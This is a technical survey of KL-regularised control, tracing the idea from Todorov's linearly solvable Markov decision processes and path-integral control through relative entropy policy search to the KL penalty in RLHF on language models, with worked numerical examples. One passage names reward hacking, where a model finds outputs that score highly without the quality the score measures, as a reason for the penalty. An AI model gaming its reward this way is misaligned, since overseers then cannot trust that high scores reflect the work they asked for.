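# KL control from linearly solvable Markov decision processes to reinforcement learning on language models

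## Control problems, sequence models and the price of departing from a reference

In KL control, a controller maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) used such a penalty to make a class of planning problems much easier to solve. About ten years later, researchers applied the idea to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules, using a network trained on real examples as the reference. The penalty is now common in language model training, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns to produce text that scores highly under a second network trained on human judgements.

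### A small decision problem

A Markov decision process describes a situation in which each choice affects the situations that follow. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the parts with a thermostat, and a simplified version is enough for the arithmetic here. The state is whether the room is cold or comfortable in a given hour, and the actions are running the heater and leaving it off. The transition probabilities govern the next state. If the heater runs, the room will be comfortable in the next hour. If it is off, a cold room stays cold and a comfortable one has an even chance of turning cold. The reward is 2 for a comfortable hour, less 1.5 whenever the heater runs. The discount factor γ, here 0.8, reduces a reward by a fifth for each hour of delay. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

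A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward. Take the policy that heats a cold room and leaves a comfortable one alone. Its two values satisfy

V(comfortable) = 2 + 0.8 × [½ V(comfortable) + ½ V(cold)]

V(cold) = −1.5 + 0.8 × V(comfortable)

and the solution is 5 for a comfortable room and 2.5 for a cold one. No other choice does better. Heating a comfortable room for an hour and then returning to the policy yields 2 − 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than 5. Leaving a cold room unheated for an hour yields 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which is less than 2.5. The policy is therefore optimal, and its values satisfy the Bellman equation,

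V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

in which r is the reward, P the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The quantity in braces is the action value Q(s, a), the return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Reinforcement learning is the name for solving such problems by trial and error, usually without knowing P in advance, and many of its algorithms work by estimating Q from experience.

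The maximum in the Bellman equation makes it nonlinear. Todorov remarked that, for a generic problem, little can be done analytically beyond writing the equation down, and the rest is numerical work. His problems minimise costs, while the thermostat example maximises rewards, but this changes only the signs. He also added a KL cost that makes the equation linear.

### Measuring a departure

The KL divergence KL(u||p) is the average under u of log(u/p). Let p be a fair coin and u a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then

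KL(u||p) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so the measure is not symmetric and is not a distance in the strict sense.

KL control puts the new behaviour first in the divergence and the reference second, so each outcome's log ratio is weighted by its probability under the new behaviour. The penalty is therefore large, as Lambert notes, when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Giving half the probability to an outcome that the reference produces once in a thousand tries incurs a penalty of about 2.8 nats, while abandoning one side of a fair coin incurs only ln 2, or 0.69. This direction of the divergence thus penalises adding outcomes that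 are rare under the reference much more than dropping common ones. The penalty is infinite if the new behaviour gives any probability to an outcome that the reference rules out. Todorov forbids this by requiring that a transition with zero probability in the uncontrolled system keep zero probability under control.

### How a next-token predictor becomes a policy

A sequence model gives a probability for each possible next item in a sequence, given the items before it. In a language model these items, called tokens, are words and pieces of words. In other sequence models they may be notes in a melody or characters in a string that encodes a molecule. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence.

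Maximum-likelihood pretraining adjusts the model to make the sequences in a large body of data as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the average of −log(probability) over the actual next tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one quarter, the loss at that position is 1.39; at one half it falls to 0.69. This is also a KL problem, but with the arguments reversed. Lambert shows that the loss equals the KL divergence of the data from the model, plus a constant. The loss is high when the model gives very low probability to something common in the data, so pretraining pushes the model to cover the data broadly.

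That loss doesn't measure whether a finished sequence is good. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), who introduced *Sequence Tutor* to fine-tune such networks, describe melodies that wander without a theme and networks that repeat the same token too often. A reward function can specify what makes a sequence good, but using one requires first treating the model as a policy.

Text generation can be written as a standard Markov decision process, as Han and Hu (2026) do in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is the old prefix with the new token attached. For example, from "The room is", the action "cold" always leads to "The room is cold". An end-of-sequence token moves the process into a final state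 with no further reward. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished response receives its score, and there is no discounting. The value of a prefix is therefore the expected score if the model continues from there.

All the randomness in this process comes from the policy. Text generation is therefore close to Todorov's setting, in which the controller has no separate set of actions and directly chooses the probabilities of the next states. When each token leads to exactly one new prefix, choosing token probabilities also sets the next-state probabilities, and the KL divergence is the same for both. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a neuroscience paper that builds on the same framework, relies on this one-to-one match in mazes, where its model treats each move and the square it leads to as interchangeable.

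Researchers describe text generation in different terms. Jaques and colleagues call it non-Markovian, since the next token depends on the whole history. Taking the whole history as the state restores the Markov property but makes the number of states enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, so no table of values like the thermostat's is possible and a neural network has to generalise across prefixes. Lambert prefers to treat the entire response as one action, with the prompt as the state and no transitions. Such one-step problems are called contextual bandits, and Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) use that term for the same simplification in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. For a single response with a single score, treating the response token by token or as one action leads to the same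 expected reward. The two descriptions differ in conversation, because the next state then includes the human's reply, which the model does not control. Conversations also involve more actions. Clay and colleagues estimate more than 10,000 for a multi-turn conversation, against 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

### Reward minus a price

The methods from 2006 onward all optimise some version of one objective:

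maximise (expected reward under π) − β × KL(π||reference)

Here π is the policy in training and β is the penalty strength, the amount of reward that offsets one unit of divergence. The lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) illustrate the trade-off with a coin. The reference is a fair coin, heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the controller may bias the coin by any amount. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average. A coin that never lands heads avoids that cost but adds a divergence of 0.69, which is worse than leaving the coin fair. The best coin lands heads 27% of the time, at a total cost of about 0.38.

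Those figures assume that β is 1. When β is 5, the best coin lands heads 45% of the time and barely differs from the reference coin, but when β is 0.2, it lands heads less than 1% of the time. The equations in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* show that a β of zero leaves an ordinary reward problem and an infinite β leaves only the penalty for departing from the reference. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on language models, includes the KL term in its objective but then sets β to zero, although Lambert finds a KL penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

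Todorov's interpretation of the KL cost applies unchanged to text. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is the log of the ratio of the state's controlled probability to its uncontrolled probability, and the KL divergence is the expected price. Prices are negative for states that the controller makes less likely, so it receives a payment when one of them occurs.

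For a language model, the penalty for departing from the reference is a sum over tokens. If the policy in training gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, producing that token adds ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2, or about 0.69, to the penalty. If a later token has probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference, it subtracts 0.69. The sum of these log ratios over a response is a single-sample estimate of the divergence, and it can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contains this token-by-token estimate, which takes little computation. The model in training writes a response, both models assign probabilities to its tokens, and the program subtracts one set of logarithms from the other, so the reference never has to generate text.

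Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant c and leave the divergence unscaled, which is equivalent to using c in place of β. Clay and colleagues, including Jaques, still use this form in 2026. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty. Todorov's 2006 formulation has no coefficient because rescaling the other costs has the same effect.

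### What separates the versions

The versions use the same formula but differ in what the reference is, whether it changes during training, and what the penalty is meant to prevent.

The reference can describe how a system behaves when nobody controls it, which Todorov calls its passive dynamics. It can also be the policy from the previous round of training, or a uniform policy that treats every action alike, in which case the penalty for departing from it only discourages certainty. With language models, the reference is a pretrained network that holds a great deal of information, such as which words follow which and which strings of characters are plausible molecules, so the penalty also discourages forgetting that information.

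A penalty for departing from a fixed reference limits the total change, whereas one with a moving reference limits only the change in each round. In the coin example, a fixed reference keeps the optimum at 27% heads, however long the optimisation lasts. If each newly biased coin instead becomes the reference for the next round, the best probability of heads falls from 50% to 27%, then to 12%, then to 5%, and continues towards zero. RLHF usually has a fixed reference, most often the model after training on example instructions and answers, though Lambert adds that an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself can be used.

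The methods differ most in why they use the KL cost. Todorov used it to make the mathematics tractable, not to protect against any particular problem. According to Jaques and colleagues, Ψ-learning later used it to keep each policy update conservative, and G-learning used it to counter the over-estimation of action values. *Sequence Tutor* used it to retain what a network had learned from data while an imperfect reward corrected some of the network's faults.

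Papers on language models give overlapping but different reasons for penalizing departure from the reference. Clay and colleagues want to prevent both loss of fluency and reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score highly but lack the quality the score is meant to measure. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* aims to keep the policy away from regions where the learned reward model is unreliable, while *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* aims to preserve fluency and diversity. There is no obvious reason why one value of β should suit all these aims.

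| Method | Year | Reference | Purpose of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly solvable Markov decision processes | 2006 | Passive dynamics, fixed | Make the control problem tractable |
| Relative entropy policy search | 2010 | Previous policy, renewed each round | Keep policy updates conservative |
| Ψ-learning | 2012 | Previous policy, renewed each round | Keep policy updates conservative |
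| G-learning | 2016 | Uniform policy, fixed | Counter over-estimated action values |
| Sequence Tutor | 2017 | Network pretrained on data, fixed | Retain what the network learned from data |
| Offline dialogue training | 2019–2020 | Pretrained dialogue model, fixed | Guard against wrong values for replies the dataset hardly contains |
| RLHF on language models | 2019 onward | Pretrained or instruction-tuned model, usually fixed | Keep text fluent and limit exploitation of the reward model |

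## Linearly solvable Markov decision processes: how a KL cost makes control linear

Todorov chose the KL cost in 2006 so that the minimisation in the Bellman equation would have an exact solution, making control problems quick to solve. Linear algebra and convex optimisation had by then made many hard problems easy, but reinforcement learning had gained little from either. Its problems usually offered a finite list of unrelated actions, so finding the best one meant trying them all.

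The construction starts from the passive dynamics, a Markov chain that moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′|s). *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) usually defines this chain as a random walk when the states are discrete. The controller can replace p(s′|s) with any distribution u(s′|s) that assigns zero probability to transitions that are impossible under p. A symbolic action such as "go left" matters only through its transition probabilities, which can vary continuously.

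Without a control cost, the problem would be trivial, because the controller would put all the probability on the state with the lowest cost (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*). The cost of a step is therefore q(s) + KL(u||p), where q(s) is the cost of being in state s and can take any form.

### The best transition probabilities

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onward. The Bellman equation is

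v(s) = min over u of { q(s) + Σ u(s′|s) [ log(u(s′|s)/p(s′|s)) + v(s′) ] }

The square bracket adds the price of a transition, which is its log ratio, to the cost that remains after it. At the minimum this total must be the same for every next state. If it were lower for one of them, moving a little probability there would reduce the expected cost. Write c for the common total, so that log(u/p) = c − v(s′). Then u is proportional to p × exp(−v(s′)), and because the probabilities must sum to one,

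u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) / Σ p(s″|s) exp(−v(s″))

where the sum runs over all next states s″. Todorov obtains this with a Lagrange multiplier and checks that the second derivative is positive, so the solution is a minimum. The controller reweights the passive dynamics, favouring states with low remaining cost, and then renormalises, an operation known as exponential tilting. It no longer has to search through actions.

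In a one-step example, the passive dynamics lead from the start state to one of two final states, B with probability 0.9 or C with probability 0.1. The start state and C have cost 0, and B has cost 3. The weights are 0.9 × e⁻³ = 0.045 for B and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for C. Their sum is 0.145, so the controlled probability of C is 0.1/0.145 = 0.69.

| Choice | Probability of C | Expected final cost | KL cost | Total |
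|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chain alone | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Always go to C | 1.00 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Optimal control | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.93 |

The optimum leaves a 31% chance of reaching B because removing it would add more KL cost than it would save in final cost. The total cost is also the same for both outcomes, as it should be. Reaching C has a KL cost of ln(0.69/0.1) = 1.93 and no final cost, while reaching B has a KL cost of −1.07 and a final cost of 3, which also add up to 1.93.

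### A linear equation for desirability

Since the bracket equals c for every next state, its average is c too, and the minimum drops out of the Bellman equation:

v(s) = q(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

The last term is a soft minimum. In the example it turns remaining costs of 3 and 0 into 1.93, which lies between their passive average of 2.7 and their true minimum of 0. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in their review *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, show that scaling up the other costs brings the soft minimum closer to the true minimum. Any deterministic Markov decision process is therefore a limit of problems in this class.

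One substitution finishes the job. Let z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which the 2009 paper calls the desirability function because it is large where the remaining cost is small. Exponentiating both sides gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The desirability of a state is a weighted sum of the desirabilities of its successors, with weights known in advance. In the one-step example, z at the start is 0.145, the sum already calculated, and −ln 0.145 recovers the cost of 1.93. Over the whole state space, z = GPz, where P is the matrix of passive probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(s)). The solution z is therefore an eigenvector of GP with eigenvalue 1.

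Todorov finds z by power iteration, which sets every entry of z to 1 and multiplies by GP repeatedly until the entries stop changing. Suppose a state costs 1 per step. At each step, the passive chain moves from it to a zero-cost goal with probability ½ and otherwise stays put. The equation for this state is z = e⁻¹(½z + ½), and the iteration gives 1, 0.368, 0.252, 0.230, 0.226 and converges to 0.225. The optimal cost is therefore 1.49, compared with 2 under the passive chain. The error shrinks by a factor of ½e⁻¹, or 0.18, at each step. In larger problems too, convergence is faster when states are costly and when the passive chain reaches a goal often. On randomly generated problems, Todorov found that the number of iterations did not systematically grow with the number of states.

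A standard linear solver can also solve the equation once the values at the goals are filled in. In the 2009 paper, Todorov compares this with policy iteration, which alternates between solving a linear system to evaluate the current policy and improving that policy. Solving the KL problem takes one linear solve and no improvement step, so he counts it as half a step of policy iteration.

Discounting makes the equation nonlinear. If future cost is multiplied by a discount factor α below 1, z(s′) is replaced by z(s′)^α and the equation becomes z = GPz^α, with the power taken entry by entry. Todorov observed that the iteration still converged rapidly, but methods that depend on adding solutions no longer apply. Problems with a fixed horizon, goal states or an average cost per step remain linear. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*,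 describe the absence of discounting as standard for this class, though the later work on melodies and molecules uses discounts.

### Shortest paths and ordinary problems

The 2006 paper tested the method on problems that contain no KL cost of their own. The simplest was finding shortest paths in a graph. Todorov took a random walk on the graph as the passive dynamics and assigned a cost of ρ to each step spent away from the destination. Forcing a move that the random walk makes with probability p has a KL cost of −log p, so the KL cost of a step is bounded. As ρ grows, the step costs dominate and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a small grid with ρ = 50, rounding v/ρ down gave every length exactly. With ρ = 1, the values were too large but almost perfectly proportional to the correct ones, with an R² of 0.997 between the two solutions.

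The excess at low ρ is smaller for states from which there are several ways to succeed, so the KL cost favours those states. In an example from 2009, a state from which either of two routes works has a cost equal to its true distance, because the controller can leave the random walk unchanged. A state that needs a particular turn has a cost 0.6 above its true distance, because the controller has to change the random walk to make that turn.

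Todorov repeated the shortest-path test on a 2003 map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. With ρ = 40, the linear method recovered every path length after rounding and ran about five times faster than exact dynamic programming. Todorov had not yet thoroughly compared it with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. Numerical precision also limits how large ρ can be. The longest path had 15 links, so at ρ = 40 the smallest desirabilities were below e⁻⁶⁰⁰, and double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero at about e⁻⁷⁴⁵. In trials with ρ between 25 and 70, small values caused errors in path length and large values caused underflow, but a range in between caused neither.

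An ordinary problem with a list of actions, each with a transition distribution and a cost, must be translated into a linearly solvable one. Todorov calls this translation an embedding. It requires a state cost q and passive dynamics p such that, for every action, q plus the KL divergence of the action's distribution from p equals the action's original cost. These conditions are linear in q and log p, and they have a solution if the actions in a state are sufficiently different from one another and can all lead to the same next states. In the new problem, the controller can choose the original actions at their original costs, as well as every distribution in between.

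The 2006 test used a grid with obstacles and two goals. Each action reached its intended square with probability 0.8, and costs were random numbers between 1 and 10. The optimal values of the original and embedded problems had an R² of 0.986. Values were lower in the embedded problem, as expected, because it allows a wider choice of controls. A high R² doesn't show that the resulting policy is good, and Todorov tested the policy directly in his 2009 paper, using a machine that deteriorates over 50 time steps while its owner decides how much to spend on repairs. The R² was 0.993 for this problem. Choosing the original action nearest to the optimal KL control cost 0.9% more than the true optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error in either case.

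Fifteen years after the original paper, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* reported a similar result on a seven-level decision tree with random costs at each node. When the reference distribution was uniform over the two branches, the linear method found paths whose average cost was close to the minimum.

### Learning without a model

The linear equation also leads to a learning rule for a controller that doesn't know p or q. The sum Σ p(s′|s) z(s′) is an average over passive transitions, so a sample can stand in for it. After observing state s, its cost q and the next state s′, Z-learning makes the update

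z(s) ← (1 − η) z(s) + η exp(−q) z(s′)

where η is a learning rate that decreases over time. Q-learning, the standard method for comparison, estimates a value for every action in every state and takes the best of them at each update. Z-learning keeps one number per state and takes no maximum or minimum. It learns the value of optimal control while watching a system that nobody is controlling.

To compare the two algorithms, Todorov built pairs of grid problems with identical optimal values, one in KL form and one with a list of actions. The algorithms converged at the same rate on the small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on the large one. The 2009 paper added versions that act on their current estimates instead of moving at random. Both algorithms improved, and Z-learning stayed ahead. All these problems were designed to belong to the KL class, so the experiments measure the advantage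 of exploiting that structure where it is known to exist. Z-learning also depends more on a model once it stops sampling passively, because each update must then be corrected by the ratio of passive to actual transition probability, which requires knowing p.

### Whole trajectories and combined tasks

Applying the linear equation repeatedly, from each state to its successors, gives a formula for whole trajectories. The desirability of a state is the average of exp(−total state cost) over passive trajectories that start there. In the one-step example, this exponential is e⁻³ for nine passive trajectories in ten and 1 for the other, so the average is again 0.145. Under optimal control, the probability of a trajectory is its passive probability multiplied by exp(−total state cost) and divided by the desirability z of the starting state, which is the same kind of reweighting that the controller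 applies to a single step.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior and exp(−cost) as the likelihood. Todorov used this correspondence to solve control problems of this type with methods of statistical inference. He also used it to infer an optimal controller's costs from its observed behaviour, by solving a convex optimisation problem instead of repeatedly guessing a cost function and computing the behaviour it would produce.

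The 2009 paper also showed how to combine solutions. Take several tasks with the same passive dynamics and the same costs along the way, differing only in their final costs g₁, g₂ and so on, and suppose their desirability functions z₁, z₂ are known. If a new task has a final cost g that satisfies

exp(−g) = w₁ exp(−g₁) + w₂ exp(−g₂)

at every final state, then its desirability function is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with no further optimisation.

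For instance, suppose the earlier example has a second task in which B costs 0 and C costs 3. The desirability of the start state under this task is 0.905. If the combined task weights the first task's desirabilities by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2, its final costs are 1.43 for B and 0.21 for C. Its desirability at the start is 0.8 × 0.145 + 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.297, the same as solving it from scratch would give. The optimal control for the combined task is a mixture of the two original controls. Their shares in each state are proportional to w₁z₁ and w₂z₂, so a task has more influence in states from which it is easier to complete.

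The rule combines exponentials of the costs, so the new final cost is a soft minimum of the old ones. This suits a goal such as "reach either exit". The formula doesn't cover adding two cost functions to express "satisfy both demands".

Researchers still use this property. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a matrix with one row for each ordinary state and one column for each final state. Each entry sums over the passive trajectories from the ordinary state to the final state, weighting each trajectory by the exponential of its rewards along the way. Multiplying the matrix by the exponentiated final rewards gives the optimal desirability of every state, for any choice of final rewards. In the one-step example, the matrix is the single row (0.9, 0.1). Tse and colleagues use a related representation and note the limitation that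 it changes when rewards at intermediate states change. They also replace the passive dynamics with a default policy over actions, so the reference describes how an agent acts rather than how a system evolves without control. Both groups maximise reward, so the desirability becomes exp(v/β), and they write the penalty strength β as λ.

### Path-integral control in continuous time

In 2005, a year before Todorov, the physicist Kappen reached a similar result by another route in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*. The paper considers systems that drift, receive random kicks and respond to a control force u. The cost includes effort (½Ru² in one dimension), an arbitrary cost V that depends on position and time, and a cost at the end. The continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation contains the squared gradient of the remaining cost J. Kappen substituted J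 = −λ log ψ and set λ = Rν, where ν is the noise variance. The squared term then cancels, leaving a linear equation for ψ, which corresponds to the desirability.

The effort term in this problem is implicitly a KL cost. Over a short interval h, noise of standard deviation σ spreads the next position in a bell curve, and the control u shifts the curve without changing its width. Todorov calculates the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted curves as hu²/(2σ²), which is the usual quadratic cost of effort. A continuous-time controller can only shift the distribution, while one in the discrete class can also change its shape freely. Dvijotham and Todorov report that this extra freedom makes no difference to the optimal control as the intervals become very short.

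Kappen's ψ is an average over uncontrolled paths, which physicists call a path integral, so a computer can estimate it by simulation. The simulation releases many particles from the present position and lets them move without control. Particles that pass through costly regions are likely to be removed, and each survivor gets a weight of exp(−end cost/λ). The optimal control at the present moment is the weighted average of the survivors' first random kicks, so kicks that led to better outcomes count more.

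Estimates from uncontrolled paths can be poor because good outcomes may be rare without control. Kappen simulated a particle that has to pass through one of two slits, where most uncontrolled paths hit the barrier. Even with 100,000 samples, the estimated cost was off by up to about 6. Sampling around the best noise-free routes, and correcting the weights for the change, reduced the largest error to about 0.1 with only 100 paths. In a second two-slit example, noise changed the best strategy. While the slits are far off, the controller steers towards the point midway between them, because random movement will probably carry the particle towards one or the other. It steers towards one slit only once the remaining time falls below 1/ν.

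The two lines of work were independent, according to Dvijotham and Todorov, although both built on Fleming and Mitter's 1982 result about filtering. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) then rewrote Todorov's class of problems as minimising a single KL divergence, showed that path-integral control is a special case, and called the framework KL control theory.

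The sampling method has become practical in robotics because graphics processors can simulate many paths at once. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) lists applications including driving, drone flight and a four-legged robot that updates its plan 100 times a second using 30 to 50 parallel simulations.

### When the controller cannot choose every transition

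Todorov listed the limitations of the class in 2009. The control cost must be a KL divergence, which he did not regard as very restrictive. This cost depends on the noise, so control costs are high in a system with little randomness. Raising the state costs compensates for this only until exp(−q) underflows. He considered it a more significant limitation that noise and control must be able to produce the same transitions. The derivation of u* assumes that the controller can impose any distribution over the states that the passive chain can reach, and many systems don't allow this.

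In the thermostat example from the previous section, no policy can make a comfortable room turn cold with probability above 0.5, but tilting the passive dynamics could require a probability of 0.9.

Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, illustrate the objection with a car climbing a hill in wind and rain. If the state includes the weather, the controller would be changing the weather, because the formula for u* raises the probability of every desirable next state, including those that are desirable because the weather is good.

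Suppose a drone will face fair or foul wind with equal probability whatever it does, and the remaining cost is 0 in fair wind and 2 in foul. The true expected cost is 1. The linear equation gives −ln(½ + ½e⁻²) ≈ 0.57, because its solution raises the probability of fair wind to 0.88 and incurs a KL cost for doing so. The drone cannot change the wind, so this estimate is too low, and the policy based on it treats fair wind as more likely than it is.

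Bušić and Meyn correct this by splitting the state into a part that the controller influences and a part governed by nature. Nature's transition probabilities stay fixed, and the KL cost applies only to changes in the controller's. The optimal control is still an exponential tilt, but the exponent is now the remaining value averaged over nature's possible next states. Averaging before exponentiating gives a different result from averaging after, so desirability no longer satisfies a linear equation and the eigenvector method fails.

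Their replacement solves a family of problems at once, one for each value of a number ζ that multiplies the state reward and so acts as the inverse of the penalty strength β. At ζ = 0, control gains nothing, so the reference behaviour is optimal. A differential equation describes how the value function changes as ζ grows, and each step in solving it requires inverting a matrix. In an earlier paper on the method, *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes*, Bušić and Meyn (2016) say the drawback of the original approach is that it does not allow hard constraints.

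The 2018 paper applies the method to a drone flying to a target through changing wind. The problem has 1,125 states, from a 15 × 15 grid and five wind conditions, and a standard laptop computed the optimal policies for a range of ζ in less than an hour. The drone made little effort when it was far from the target, most likely because it was waiting for a favorable wind, according to the authors. The method is more general than Todorov's but requires more computation, since Todorov's needed only repeated multiplication by a matrix that is mostly zeros.

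Continuous-time methods have the same problem. Patil notes that every derivation of path-integral control yields optimal control only when a transformation makes the underlying equation linear, and that nobody had satisfactorily removed this restriction by 2025. The version commonly used on robots relies on a heuristic to get around it. Esterhuysen and Jonsson assume that for every reweighting of the default transitions, some policy produces it. Deterministic problems such as text generation meet this condition, so text generation is an exact case of Todorov's class.

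## When the reference is the previous policy or a uniform one: relative entropy policy search, Ψ-learning and G-learning

Todorov's reference describes how a system moves when nobody controls it. A learning agent may not know this, but it can use the policy that produced its data as the reference instead. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS; Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) uses the KL divergence from this reference, also called relative entropy, to limit how far a policy may move in each round of training.

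### How improving a policy loses information

The objective in optimal control is to maximise expected reward, and it does not take data into account. A learner that estimates this reward from a small sample will favour whatever happened to go well. Suppose a table tennis robot has tried a backhand twice in a certain position and missed both times. If the backhand really succeeds 60% of the time, two misses in a row still have a 16% chance. A policy that always takes the best action observed so far drops the backhand, so the next batch of data contains no backhands and the mistake persists. The policy settles early on a mediocre solution, which Peters and colleagues call premature convergence.

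van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, a later paper on the same method, explain what information is lost. The learner keeps its recent samples in memory, but older samples survive only through their influence on the current policy. An update that fits the recent samples better may fit the older ones worse, and the learner no longer has the older samples to check against.

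Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises reward, partly avoid the problem by taking small steps. But the size of a step in parameters is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Kakade proposed a better measure in 2002, and a year later Bagnell and Schneider showed that it approximates the KL divergence between the distributions of paths that the old and new policies generate, though only for small steps. Peters and colleagues bounded a KL divergence directly, which allows larger steps and lets the learner use data that another policy collected.

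### A bound on each step

Let q(s, a) be the share of the data in which the agent was in state s and took action a. Let p(s, a) be the corresponding long-run share under the new policy. Each update solves

maximise Σ p(s, a) r(s, a) subject to KL(p||q) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Two further conditions require p to sum to one and to be stationary, meaning that a step of the system's dynamics under the new policy leaves the share of time in each state unchanged. Without the second condition, the optimiser could assign the agent to rewarding states that it has no way of reaching. The objective is the average reward per step, with no discounting.

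The solution uses Lagrange multipliers, one called η for the KL bound and one called V(s) for the stationarity of each state. Setting the derivative with respect to p(s, a) to zero gives

p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η), where δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

and the new policy π(a|s) is proportional to the same expression within each state. This is exponential tilting again, with the observed data as the reference and η as the penalty strength. The multipliers V(s) act as a value function, so δ measures how much better an action is than the value of its state would suggest. Kappen and colleagues interpret the KL term in this method as a weight that sets how much the new policy depends on the old policy and how much on the new data.

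The values of η and V come from minimising the dual function

g(η, V) = ηε + η log Σ q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η)

which is convex in the form that Peters and colleagues use, where V is a weighted sum of chosen features of the state. Because q weights the sum, an average over the samples can replace it. The learner therefore needs no table of all states and actions. It does need δ, which involves an average over next states, and the 2010 version approximates this from observed transitions. According to van Hoof and colleagues, that approximation works well only when the environment is deterministic.

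With a single state, V cancels out of δ and only η remains. Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform starting policy and ε = 0.1. The dual is 0.1η + η ln(½e^(1/η) + ½), which reaches its minimum of 0.72 at η = 1.06. This minimum is the highest expected reward within the bound and the new probability of the better action. Each later round uses the previous round's policy as its reference.

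| Round | η | Probability of the better action | KL divergence from the previous policy | KL divergence from the uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

If the uniform policy remained the reference, the same bound would keep the probability of the better action at 0.72, however many rounds followed. When the reference moves, the bound limits the change in each round but not the total change. In the fourth round, dropping the worse action entirely gives a divergence of less than 0.001 nats, so the policy becomes deterministic. The policy can't then restore that action, because the reference gives it zero probability and the divergence would be infinite. The data must therefore identify the better action before the policy stops trying the other one.

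Van Hoof and colleagues claim as an advantage that the method sets its own penalty strength and lowers it as the policy converges, as the falling values of η illustrate. The method is also unaffected by the scale of the rewards. If the two rewards were 10 and 0, η would be ten times larger and the policies would be the same, whereas a learner with a fixed penalty strength of 1 would jump to a probability above 0.9999 in the first round.

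REPS bounds the divergence over states and actions together because a small change in a policy can greatly change where the agent spends its time. Suppose a policy leaves a room with probability 1% at each step and an update raises this to 2%. The divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004 nats, but the average stay falls from 100 steps to 50. Van Hoof and colleagues cite experiments in which bounding the state-action distribution worked better than bounding the policy alone when the steps were relatively large.

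### Toy chains, a mountain car and table tennis

Peters and colleagues first tested REPS on three small problems that have obvious solutions but are hard for ordinary policy gradients. The simplest has two states, and the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Switching incurs a penalty, while staying earns 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The second problem is a chain of five states. Returning to the start always earns 2, while moving forward earns nothing until the last state, where the agent earns 10 for each step it stays. The third problem joins two such chains at the start, with a reward of 10 at the end of one and 5 at the end of the other. In both chain problems, a learner can settle for the immediate reward of 2 and miss the larger rewards at the end.

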